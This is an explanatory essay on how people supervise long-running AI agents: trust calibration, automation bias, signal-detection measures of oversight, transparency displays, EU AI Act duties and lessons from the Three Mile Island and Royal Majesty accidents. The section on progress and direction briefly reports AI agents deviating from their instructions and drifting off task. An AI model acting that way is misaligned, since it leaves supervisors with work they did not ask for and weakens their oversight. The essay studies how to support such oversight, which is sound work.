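# What information people need to supervise AI work and to trust it the right amount

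## What does it mean to trust AI work the right amount?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, files or a code runner. Its supervisor is the person who gives it the work and must decide whether to accept the result, correct it or stop the run. Agents can now work for hours, so the supervisor often sees the work only through a status display (anything that shows what the system is doing now, from an indicator light to a live view of the agent's screen), a list of steps, some metrics or a written summary. Long before such agents existed, engineers and psychologists were studying how people judge machines they cannot fully watch, and their terms still apply.

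Suppose a hospital analyst asks an agent to merge three years of appointment records from two clinics, remove the duplicates and report how waiting times changed. The job will take about four hours, so she leaves. When she comes back, a progress panel shows that all fourteen steps are complete. Below it are the totals, with 212,400 rows read, 1,160 duplicates removed and all nine checks passed. A short summary gives the median wait as 27 days, down from 31.

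One clinic, however, writes its dates with the day first and the other with the month first. The software worked out the right order when the day was above twelve, but otherwise it swapped the day and month in the second clinic's records and gave no error message. The waiting times are wrong, but the panel looks much the same as it would if they were right. An error like this, which triggers no warning and passes the displayed checks, is called a silent defect. The analyst now has to decide whether to send the figure on.

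### Trust, reliance, misuse and disuse

The analyst's trust is her belief that the agent will do what she wants when she cannot be sure it will. Her reliance is what she does, such as forwarding the figure or not checking the raw dates. Overreliance means accepting output that is wrong, or failing to check when she should have. If she forwards the figure, she is overrelying on the agent, even if she privately doubted it.

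*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much of the later work builds on, uses a model from social psychology to separate trust from reliance. In that model, beliefs about a thing shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. In this account, trust is the attitude, an expectation that the system will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour, which also depends on factors other than trust. An analyst may trust an AI agent and still redo its data merge by hand because she is surer of her own skill. She may also forward a figure she distrusts because her meeting starts in ten minutes.

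*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found no single agreed definition of appropriate trust and noted that people often confuse it with appropriate reliance.

The standard terms for the ways reliance goes wrong come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that could have helped. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

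Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore how rare the fault is. For example, if 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a warning light comes on for 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, it will come on for 18 wrong outputs and 98 right ones. A supervisor can reasonably learn to ignore a light that is mistaken about five times out of six, but she will then ignore the 18 correct warnings too.

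Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the consequences for human performance, so that the person's role becomes a by-product of whatever the machine does. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. Asking someone to vouch for a four-hour merge based on one panel is arguably an example of abuse.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

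People trust a system the right amount when their trust matches what the system can do, which Lee and See call calibration. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it.

Trust that matches an agent's average accuracy is not very useful by itself. Suppose the analyst's agent gets 95% of its calculations and 65% of its record merges right, and she gives it equal numbers of each, so it is right 80% of the time overall. If she is 80% confident in each piece of its work, her trust is perfectly calibrated overall, but she does not know which kind of work to check. If she acts on that confidence by rejecting a random fifth of the outputs, then out of 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong, she can expect to reject 4 wrong ones and 16 right ones, and to accept the other 16 wrong ones.

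She lacks resolution, Lee and See's term for how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. With poor resolution, a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust. They also describe two kinds of specificity. Functional specificity means trusting particular functions or modes separately (the calculations, say, but not the merges) instead of holding one opinion of the whole system. Temporal specificity means adjusting trust from moment to moment as capability changes, for instance when an agent that handled the first clinic's file well reaches the second clinic's dates.

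To be calibrated, a supervisor's trust must match the AI's reliability both overall and from case to case. Matching it from case to case depends on discrimination, the ability to tell right output from wrong. A general readiness to accept output is easy to mistake for discrimination, because when most outputs are right, a person who accepts nearly everything will be right most of the time.

### Complacency and automation bias

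The analyst could approve the wrong waiting times through either complacency or automation bias. Complacency is watching too little, as when she reads the panel and never opens the merged file. Automation bias is following a wrong cue, as when she opens the file and notices a patient who seems to have waited eleven months for a routine appointment, but sets her doubt aside after looking back at the nine passed checks.

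*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues) distinguishes complacency from automation bias by the kind of error that reveals each when automation first fails after a long run of correct operation. Missing advice exposes complacency, since only someone who was watching independently would notice the gap, while incorrect advice triggers automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experiments on both, links complacency to multiple-task load, in which manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Anyone who delegates work in order to do something else deliberately creates those conditions.

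The difference between complacency and automation bias matters when deciding what to display. A prominent alert may bring a complacent supervisor's attention back to the work. But any cue added to a display can be wrong, and a supervisor prone to automation bias will follow the wrong ones too.

### A test for whether a display informs

Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, used the word "assurance" for any property or behaviour of an AI system that raises or lowers a user's trust. The panel's passed checks are assurances in this sense. A row of randomly generated ticks would also be one if it affected her trust.

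Oversight has to meet a harder standard than that. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, counts human oversight as effective when it tangibly improves outcomes, specifically by preventing or mitigating harm. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed measuring this with signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception. It separates how well an observer tells two things apart from how readily the observer gives one answer rather than the other. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments that applied the method to people checking information an AI system had extracted.

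The test needs a set of outputs whose correctness someone has established independently. Supervisors accept or reject each one, some with the display and some without it, and the experimenter counts their decisions on wrong and right outputs separately. The hit rate $H$ is the share of wrong outputs that the supervisor rejects. The false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of right outputs that she rejects. Discrimination is then

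$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean: $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.16)$ is about −1. A supervisor who rejects right and wrong outputs at the same rate has a d' of zero, whatever that rate is. The random rejecter above, at 20% for both, is an example.

The second quantity is the criterion, which measures how much sign of trouble the supervisor needs before she rejects:

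$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

One way to picture the two is to imagine that each output gives her an impression of wrongness, strong or faint. The impressions from right outputs form one bell curve, and those from wrong outputs form another. The distance between the curves is d', and c is the position of her threshold for rejecting an output, measured from the midpoint between them. A higher c means she is more reluctant to reject outputs, and a negative c means she rejects them readily. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) follows this convention, with language models in the role of supervisor.

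### Three displays compared

Suppose an agent produces 100 outputs and 20 of them are wrong. The same supervisor judges them under three conditions. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

| | No display | Reassuring display | Informative display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejections among the 20 wrong outputs | 10 | 7 | 14 |
| Rejections among the 80 right outputs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Hit rate | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
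| False-alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| d' | 0.84 | 0.90 | 1.81 |
| Criterion c | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Wrong outputs that pass | 10 | 13 | 6 |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 74 | 79 | 86 |

With no display, the hit rate is 10 out of 20 and the false-alarm rate is 16 out of 80, so d' is 0 − (−0.84), or 0.84. The reassuring display barely changes d', to 0.90, but raises the criterion from 0.42 to 0.83. The supervisor is now less willing to reject anything, right or wrong, and three more errors get through.

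Her score for correct decisions nevertheless rises from 74 to 79, because she rejects 8 fewer right outputs and accepts only 3 more wrong ones, and the score counts both kinds of error equally. An evaluation that reported only accuracy would show this as an improvement. It would show a slightly larger improvement for a supervisor who accepted all 100 outputs without checking any, since she would score 80.

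The informative display cuts false alarms by the same amount but raises the hit rate to 0.70. The criterion barely changes, while discrimination more than doubles, which means the supervisor sees a difference between right and wrong work that she did not see before.

The reassuring display prevents 8 needless rejections but adds 3 missed errors, so it is still the better choice whenever a missed error does less than about 2.7 times as much harm as a needless rejection. That might be true for draft social media posts, but it is hard to believe for hospital waiting times. Chen and colleagues recommend setting the operating point this way, by weighting misses and false alarms by the harm they do. But an instruction to be stricter or more lenient could also change the criterion, without any display. Better discrimination usually requires information that differs between right and wrong outputs,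 and the analyst's panel held very little of it.

Accuracy can also mislead by falling when the ability to tell correct work from incorrect work (d') has not. In Chen and colleagues' test of five language models, longer accounts of the work lowered accuracy from 0.80 to 0.70 but did not lower d'. Accuracy fell because the models had become more likely to reject correct work.

With only 20 wrong outputs, the standard error of each d' in the table is roughly a third of a unit. The step from 0.84 to 0.90 is therefore indistinguishable from no change, and even the step to 1.81 is only about twice its standard error. A real study needs many more wrong outputs, or many supervisors. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 also make $z$ infinite. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds half a rejection to each count and one to each total. When the numbers of right and wrong outputs differ, this correction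 can produce a positive d' for a supervisor who doesn't discriminate at all. For example, the supervisor who accepts all 100 outputs gets a d' of about 0.5. A small d' at extreme rates may therefore be an artifact of the correction.

An overseer can also reject a wrong output for a reason unrelated to the error. Chen and colleagues therefore recorded, for each wrong output the overseer rejected, whether it named the requirement that the output violated. The same check suits human supervisors, since an analyst might send back a merge with swapped dates because she dislikes the chart, without noticing the dates.

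### Why a trust questionnaire cannot replace the test

Many studies ask people how much they trust a system, which is much easier, but a trust rating doesn't measure whether the outputs people accepted were right. Both displays in the example could raise the rating, and both raise acceptance, from 74 outputs to 85 with the reassuring display and to 78 with the informative one.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and concluded that impressions such as trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately. A user may report high trust in a system because it tends to agree with them. Older findings support this conclusion. In a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke, cited by Mehrotra and colleagues, information about a system improved people's sense of its reliability but had little effect on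 their willingness to take its advice. In an experiment cited by Lee and See, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

Some behavioural measures have the same gap. Raees and Papangelis point out that the share of decisions in which people agree with the AI, or switch to its answer, doesn't show whether the AI was right. Better measures exist for advice. One is how often people who started out wrong switched to the correct answer when the AI was right. The other is how often people kept their correct answer when the AI was wrong. Both require the person to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, and 20 of the 22 experiments collected one. A supervisor who has delegated a four-hour merge has no initial answer. She decides whether to accept or reject the work,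 and d' describes that kind of decision.

Lee and See observed that people tend to rely on automation they trust, so trust questionnaires can help predict who will take up a tool and explain why someone stopped checking it. But finding out whether a display helps people catch errors requires giving them work with known errors and counting how many they catch.

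## What does a supervisor need to know?

Counting the errors that supervisors catch can show which of two displays works better, but someone first has to decide what the displays should show. Most theories about what to show come from work on aircraft, factories and military robots, whose operators watched the machine minute by minute. The theories need some adapting to apply to an agent that works alone for days.

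Suppose the hospital analyst gives her agent a longer job. The hospital has twelve outpatient clinics, and six of them began texting reminders to patients last year. Managers want to know whether to pay for reminders in the other six. She asks the agent to work out whether the reminders reduced missed appointments, using three years of records that cover about 400,000 appointments. The run starts on Monday morning and should take 72 hours. Whenever she checks on it, she can investigate further, correct the agent, stop it or let it continue.

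She needs an item of information if it could change which of those she does. Decision theorists call the benefit the value of information. Let $a$ be an action open to her, $L(a)$ the loss that follows from it, and $x$ what the item turns out to be. The value is then

$$V = \min_a E[L(a)] - E_x\big[\min_a E[L(a)\mid x]\big]$$

The first term is the loss she expects from her best choice without the item. The second is the loss she expects, on average, if she sees the item before choosing. If she would make the same choice whatever the item turned out to be, $V$ is zero and the item only uses up her attention.

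For example, the clinics use the code R for an appointment that the patient moved to another day. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the agent is counting R as missed. If she discovers this only at the end, she has to repeat all 72 hours, so the expected delay is 7.2 hours. If the agent lists its reading of the codes six hours in, she can correct it then, and the expected delay falls to 0.6 hours. The list saves 6.6 hours on average and takes a few minutes to read. At hour 60 the same list would save only 1.2 hours. (If nobody ever noticed the mistake, the managers would act on a wrong figure, which could cost far more than a delay.)

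The test has to apply to later decisions too. Learning on Monday how the clinics record cancellations may not change any decision she makes that day, but it may help her recognise an odd result on Wednesday.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See distinguished three kinds of information on which people base their trust in automation: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable and predictable it has been. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether its current use is one they intended.

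Each of these helps the analyst make a different decision. She can use the agent's record on earlier matching jobs to decide how many of its patient matches to check by hand. If she learns that the agent plans to compare the two groups of clinics without adjusting for the patients' ages, she may correct the method. If she learns that its developers built and tested it for writing software, she may ask a statistician to review the work, or decide not to delegate it.

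Lee and See advise designers to show how past performance depended on the situation, since an average may not show which work needs checking. They also recommend showing intermediate results in a form operators can understand.

Some evidence suggests that people judge the three bases of trust separately. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, people rated their trust in a pasteurisation system on a separate scale for each basis. Changes in the system's performance affected the performance rating most, while the presence of a fault affected the process rating most. Trust that rests on a single basis also tends to be fragile. An analyst who has seen only a run of good results may abandon the agent after one bad one, but if she understands its method, she can judge whether the failure matters for this job.

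### Situation awareness and agent transparency

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) describes three levels of it: perceiving the basic elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The analyst might perceive that the agent has discarded 15% of the records, but that figure alone gives her no particular reason to act. She comprehends it when she sees that nearly all the discarded records came from two clinics with old software. She can then project that the final comparison will cover ten clinics instead of twelve.

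Endsley named attention and working memory as critical limits on an operator's awareness of a situation, so a crowded display can reduce that awareness even if every item on it is true.

At the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, applied Endsley's theory to the design of interfaces for robots and unmanned vehicles. (This is a different Chen from the author of *Beyond Accuracy*.) They define transparency as how well an interface helps an operator comprehend an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. Their model has three levels:

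- **Level 1:** the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- **Level 2:** the reasoning behind those actions, and the constraints the agent took into account.
- **Level 3:** the outcomes the agent projects, how likely success or failure is, and how uncertain those projections are.

A National Academies presentation on the model phrases these as questions an operator might ask: what is going on, why is the agent doing it, and what should I expect?

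One of the Army examples shows how knowing the reasoning helps a supervisor. A planner may send a vehicle that is not the closest to the target. If the interface fades the icons of vehicles that lack the right equipment, the operator can see at a glance why the planner passed over the nearest one. Similarly, the analyst would want to know that the agent left out two clinics because their software doesn't record when patients cancelled, since she might be able to get those dates from someone at the clinics.

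Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues say an interface may not need all of the levels in their own model. An operator who has only seconds to decide may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. The analyst has three days, and many of her chances to correct the work depend on knowing the agent's reasoning.

A supervisor needs to know early how precise the agent's answer will be, not just when the run will finish. Suppose the managers will pay for reminders only if they cut missed appointments by at least 2 percentage points, and the agent can estimate by Monday evening that its final answer will have a margin of error of 4 points either way. Even if the agent then estimated a fall of 4 points, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 8. Knowing this, the supervisor could add more data, stop the run, or warn the managers not to expect a clear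 answer. She would have no reason to do any of these if a progress bar showed only that the run would finish on Thursday at nine.

Chen and colleagues found no settled view on how best to display uncertainty, but they suggest considering ranges instead of single probabilities, partly because people misread extreme values. Raising a probability from 95% to 99% increases the odds from 19:1 to 99:1, even though the change looks small. An agent matching the 400,000 records would make 20,000 wrong matches at 95% accuracy and 4,000 at 99%.

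The model is meant to produce calibrated trust. Chen and colleagues say they don't expect trust to rise with transparency, because a clearer view of an unreliable agent should lower it. They also expect workload to rise as the interface carries more information. Even so, operators in the simulation experiments in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* did better with more transparent agents.

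### Observable, predictable and directable

Knowing about a problem helps a supervisor only if they can act on it, so researchers who treat people and machines as a team also ask how each can influence the other. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues) starts from the observation that partners in joint work rely on subtle signals of whether each is still taking part. Its challenges include making agents predictable, open to direction, and clear about their status and intentions. *Coactive Design* (Johnson and colleagues, 2014), which describes an approach to building robots that work interdependently with people, condenses the requirements into observability, predictability and directability.

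An agent is observable if its partner can see the relevant parts of the agent's status and knowledge of the task. It is predictable if the partner can plan around its actions, and directable if the partner can change what it does.

The analyst can check the agent less often if its behavior is predictable. If it always pauses before excluding a clinic, she can do other work until it does, but if it sometimes guesses instead, she has to keep checking. Consistent faults are easier to manage for the same reason. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error, and that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. If an agent always swaps the day and month in one clinic's dates, the analyst can correct for it, but if it swaps some dates in some clinics, every record is suspect.

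Directability affects which information is worth showing. Israelsen describes an operator helping an unmanned ground vehicle to escape a pursuer. The operator doesn't know in detail how the vehicle makes decisions, but can question it, reject its plan or switch it from an aggressive to a conservative stance. Suppose instead that the analyst could only stop her agent. Learning on Wednesday that it had rejected a slightly better statistical method would rarely justify throwing away two days of work. If she could change the method and keep the cleaned data, the same information would be useful.

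Chen and colleagues list two related qualities from earlier research. One is committing resources in stages, so that a plan can still change, and the other is letting operators compare solutions in a "what if" mode. For instance, the agent could try both statistical methods on one clinic before spending two days on either.

Correcting work also takes more information than rejecting it. In one outcome that Chen and colleagues list, the automation is wrong and the operator overrides it, but makes the wrong adjustment. If the agent reported that patients missed 60% of their appointments, the analyst would know something had gone wrong. To fix the figure, she would need to know that the agent had counted rearranged appointments as missed.

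The supervisor also has to tell the agent what she knows. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal et al., 2024) identifies twelve problems, some in conveying information from the agent to the user, some in conveying it from the user to the agent, and some that affect all communication between them. A display that only informs the supervisor gives her no way to tell the agent what the managers want.

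### What ordinary displays leave out

Most agents offer some mix of a status display, metrics and a summary of next steps. In the terms of the theories above, the status display helps the supervisor perceive the current state, the metrics describe performance, and the summary covers intentions. The table lists what each could offer the analyst, followed by some things that none of them would normally include.

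| Information | Example from the reminder study | What she might do | Usual place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current step | The matching of patient records has not moved for two hours | Restart that step | Status display |
| Counts and checks | The agent discarded 15% of the records | Open a sample of them | Metrics |
| Next action | The agent will compare the two groups of clinics | Ask for a before-and-after comparison too | Next-step summary |
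| Assumption | Code R means "missed" | Correct the code | None |
| Something sought and not found | No start date for reminders at the eye clinic | Supply the date | None |
| Rejected option | No adjustment for age, because a fifth of birth dates are blank | Get the dates from another system | None |
| Goal as the agent understands it | Fewer missed appointments | Change the outcome it measures | None |

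These omissions occur because status displays, metrics and next-step summaries all describe past or planned events. An assumption isn't an event, so there may be no step that shows the agent deciding that R meant "missed". A search that found nothing can look the same in a list of steps as one that succeeded. A rejected option produces no further steps, so it disappears from the account.

Most of this fits within the transparency model, because the model includes constraints and trade-offs between alternatives. Chen and colleagues also describe a robot that accompanies soldiers. It should tell its operator when it doesn't know something, such as where it could shelter from enemy fire.

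A three-day analysis involves hundreds of small assumptions, more than anyone would read. The agent could shorten the list with the value-of-information test, by rerunning part of the analysis with a different assumption and seeing how much the answer changes. If leaving out the rearranged appointments shrinks the estimated benefit of reminders from 4 points to 1, the agent should put its interpretation of R at the top of the analyst's screen. Assumptions that barely affect the estimate can stay in a file that she opens only when something looks odd.

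This filter works only for assumptions that the agent identifies as assumptions. In the earlier merge, the software swapped days and months without indicating that it had made a choice, so a list of stated assumptions would probably have left the error out. The analyst still needs to look at some of the raw records.

### Progress and direction

Progress is how far the work has advanced towards the goal the agent is pursuing. Direction is whether that goal is the right one.

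By Wednesday the agent has finished ten of its fourteen steps on schedule and passed every check. It has read the codes correctly this time. In the clinics that send reminders, missed appointments have fallen from 11% to 7%, and the agent concludes in its draft summary that the reminders work. But late cancellations there have risen from 5% to 9% over the same period. Patients who used to forget now cancel the evening before, which is too late to offer the slot to anyone else, so the share of empty slots is still 16%.

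The managers wanted fewer empty slots, but the analyst wrote "missed appointments" because the two had always seemed the same, and the agent answered the question she asked. None of the progress measures could reveal the problem, because they all compare the work with her request. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, make the same point about automated laboratories. A system may carry out the requested protocol, take a valid measurement and draw a consistent conclusion, but still investigate the wrong research question. They conclude that checking the instruments and checking the science require different evaluators.

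Work can stray from even a well-chosen goal. Zhu and Cai describe a 2025 study in which AI agents operating atomic-force microscopes sometimes deviated from their instructions, which the researchers called "sleepwalking". They also cite a finding that AI agents debating a problem with one another can drift away from it over successive turns. The question may also stop mattering, for example if the managers decide on Tuesday to replace the whole booking system, but the agent will carry on unless someone tells it.

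A display can show what the agent is aiming at, so that someone who knows what the work is for can check whether the goal is right. The display can't settle that by itself, because the answer depends partly on what the managers want. Chen and colleagues write that a mismatch between the operator's intent and the predicted outcome should prompt the operator to consider other plans. On Monday morning, the agent could have shown the analyst the final results table with its headings but no figures. She might then have noticed that it had no column for late cancellations and added one before the agent spent three days on the analysis.

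Zhu and Cai list what has to go right for delegation to be safe, including correctly interpreting the request and observing the final state and any important side effects. They argue that an agent's explanation verifies none of these, so a fluent account of why missed appointments are the right measure would be a poor substitute for checking them.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to give overseers some of this information. Under Article 13, the systems must be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Each system's instructions for use must cover its intended purpose, its accuracy, and foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. In Lee and See's terms, this is mainly information about purpose and performance.

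Under Article 14, the system's design must enable the people who oversee it to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system, which is a basic form of directability.

Neither article specifically mentions the assumptions behind a particular result, or whether the system is pursuing the right goal. One could argue that the duty extends to such assumptions because nobody can interpret the reminder study correctly without knowing how the agent read code R. The study probably falls outside the high-risk category.

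The duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports the new dates.

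## What did displays do for operators of earlier automation?

Investigators have reconstructed what operators were looking at when automation failed in some accidents at power stations and at sea. In the two accidents below, information about the fault was available, but the displays the operators relied on looked the same as they would have if everything had been working.

### A light that showed a command

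On 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. It should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. When the valve's indicator light in the control room went out, the operators assumed that the valve had closed.

The light showed only that a signal had been sent telling the valve to close. Nothing in the circuit checked whether the valve had moved. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported later that year, the light had been added in response to an earlier failure in which the same valve stuck open.

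Bayes' rule shows how little the light could tell them. Once the signal to close has gone out, the odds that the valve is stuck, given that the light is off, are

$$\frac{P(\text{stuck}\mid\text{off})}{P(\text{shut}\mid\text{off})}=\frac{P(\text{stuck})}{P(\text{shut})}\times\frac{P(\text{off}\mid\text{stuck})}{P(\text{off}\mid\text{shut})}$$

The light goes off in both cases, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they were. If the valve sticks once in 50 times, an operator who sees that the light is off should still think there is a 1 in 50 chance that it has stuck. Suppose the plant had instead fitted a sensor to the valve itself, and the sensor was right 95% of the time. A reading of "shut" would then cut the chance to about 1 in 900, and a reading of "open" would raise it to 28%. (These figures are invented.)

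Another instrument showed that the pipe beyond the valve was hot, which suggested a leak, but the operators were used to high readings there because the system had been leaking for some time. They had no gauge for the water around the reactor core, so they judged it from the level in a connected tank. Steam was forming elsewhere in the system and pushing water into that tank, so the level looked high, and they cut back the emergency cooling.

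Other investigations attributed the accident to operator error. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been relatively minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it didn't think this explained the fundamental causes. The operators had never been specifically trained in the dangers of saturation, the condition in which cooling water reaches its boiling point, even though the plant's owner believed saturation had occurred there a year before.

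### The map on the Royal Majesty

Lee and See's example of misuse, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, had more elaborate displays. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces the accident to a loose cable. About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995, its satellite positioning (GPS) receiver began to lose the signal from its antenna. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading, without accounting for drift caused by wind or current. The following night the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue cost about $7 million. By the NTSB's count, the crew had missed the error for more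 than 34 hours, ten hours longer than in Lee and See's account.

The receiver signalled the change in four ways:

- It chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm.
- It showed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on its own screen, which was about three inches high and stood in the chart room behind the officers' console.
- It marked its position data as invalid, for any connected equipment that read the mark.
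- It closed a switch that could have set off an external alarm.

Nobody had connected an alarm to the switch, and the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read the mark, so the officers' console kept showing a detailed map with the ship on its planned track. The officers knew what the two labels meant and had seen them on other occasions. They all testified that they didn't see them on this voyage, although they copied coordinates from the same small screen every hour.

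The bridge also had a position alarm, which was supposed to catch bad data. It compared the receiver's position with one that the autopilot calculated for itself, and sounded if the two differed by more than 200 metres. Let $p_0$ be the last good position, $v$ the ship's velocity according to its own speed log and compass, and $w$ the drift. Then

$$p_{\text{true}} = p_0 + \int (v + w)\,dt \qquad\qquad p_{\text{receiver}} = p_{\text{autopilot}} = p_0 + \int v\,dt$$

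Both calculated positions started from the same readings and left out the drift $w$, so they agreed however strong the drift was, and the alarm could not sound. The true error, $\int w\,dt$, grew at an average of about half a knot until it reached 17 miles. The hourly plots on the paper chart had the same weakness, because the officers took those positions from the receiver.

The ship also carried Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, which showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems twice that afternoon and found them about a mile apart. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them, because the gap should have been obvious by then.

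The map also affected how the officers interpreted what they saw outside, and the NTSB said they were in effect "sailing the map display". The chief officer expected to pass a buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and a radar target appeared at about the right time and place. The target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He did nothing when lookouts reported unfamiliar red lights, and later blue and white water ahead.

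The officers had reason to be confident, since the GPS had worked well for three and a half years and its earlier failures had set off the position alarm. They had come to rely on that alarm instead of looking at the labels. The NTSB called this habit primary/backup inversion, following a 1980 paper by Wiener and Curry. The depth alarm might have warned them up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it at its harbour setting of zero metres.

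The two accidents needed different fixes. At Three Mile Island, the plant needed a sensor that measured the valve's actual position. On the Royal Majesty, a screen already showed the receiver's true state, but that screen was in the next room, and the map did not show that its positions had become estimates. The NTSB recommended alarms that keep sounding until someone silences them, and bridge systems that compare independent position sources and alert the crew when the positions differ.

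### Experiments in which better displays helped

Accident reports describe cases where displays failed, so they can't show how much a better display would help in general. Researchers have studied this by putting operators in simulators with and without particular information.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied pilots flying in icing conditions. Ice can make an aircraft stall, and the right response to ice on the wings may be wrong for ice on the tail. A decision aid based on a neural network helped the pilots detect and handle the ice, but it was sometimes wrong. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw continual updates of its confidence in its own performance.

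The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working. The reduction in stalls is the strongest evidence of the three because it measures what happened to the aircraft. The updates gave pilots what Lee and See call temporal specificity, a reason to trust the aid more on one approach than on another. The updates could do this only because the aid's confidence was somewhat related to whether it was right.

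Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 study of an aid for telling friend from foe in combat. People who knew the aid's overall reliability relied on it more than people who did not. Knowing the figure made them readier to accept the aid's answers in general, since a single overall figure can't show which answers are mistakes.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) found a similar result to the icing study in planning for unmanned vehicles. Participants directed a mixed group of vehicles while a software agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, which followed the model described earlier. In three of the eight missions at each level, the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information,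 such as the commander's intent.

Someone who always accepted the agent's first choice would have been right in five of eight missions (62.5%). Operators performed better as transparency increased, and neither their workload nor their response time rose. Their trust also increased, although the agent was wrong equally often at every level of transparency, so the improvement in their decisions is better evidence for the display than the increase in trust.

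Showing operators more information doesn't raise their trust indefinitely. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) covers two studies of interfaces built on the same model. Operators performed better with more information, but their trust stopped rising once the interface also displayed uncertainty, which fits the model's aim of calibrated trust.

*Making Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Limits Visible* (Seppelt and Lee, 2007) tested a continuous display for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. Such systems can brake only so hard, and drivers who don't know the limit may wait too long to take over. The display was a shape that changed with the gap to the car ahead, the speed at which the gap was closing and the time left before a collision. Drivers in a simulator used it to judge when the system was approaching its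 limits. With the display, drivers in traffic switched off the cruise control before trouble developed. When the system couldn't brake hard enough, they braked faster and more consistently than drivers without the display, and had no collisions. Seppelt and Lee saw continuous information as a promising alternative to a warning that sounds only when a crash is imminent.

A continuous display helps only if people keep looking at it. The label on the Royal Majesty's receiver was visible for most of the voyage. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) describes an experiment by Okamura and Yamada in which people kept overrelying on an AI system even though an indicator of its reliability was constantly in view. An additional signal that drew their attention changed their behaviour.

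Fukuchi and Yamada built on this with software that predicts whether a cue will bring a person's reliance closer to the AI's chance of success, and can leave the cue out if it won't. In their test, people decided 60 times whether to read distorted characters themselves or leave them to an AI. People delegated less well when the software withheld cues at random, but not when it chose which ones to withhold.

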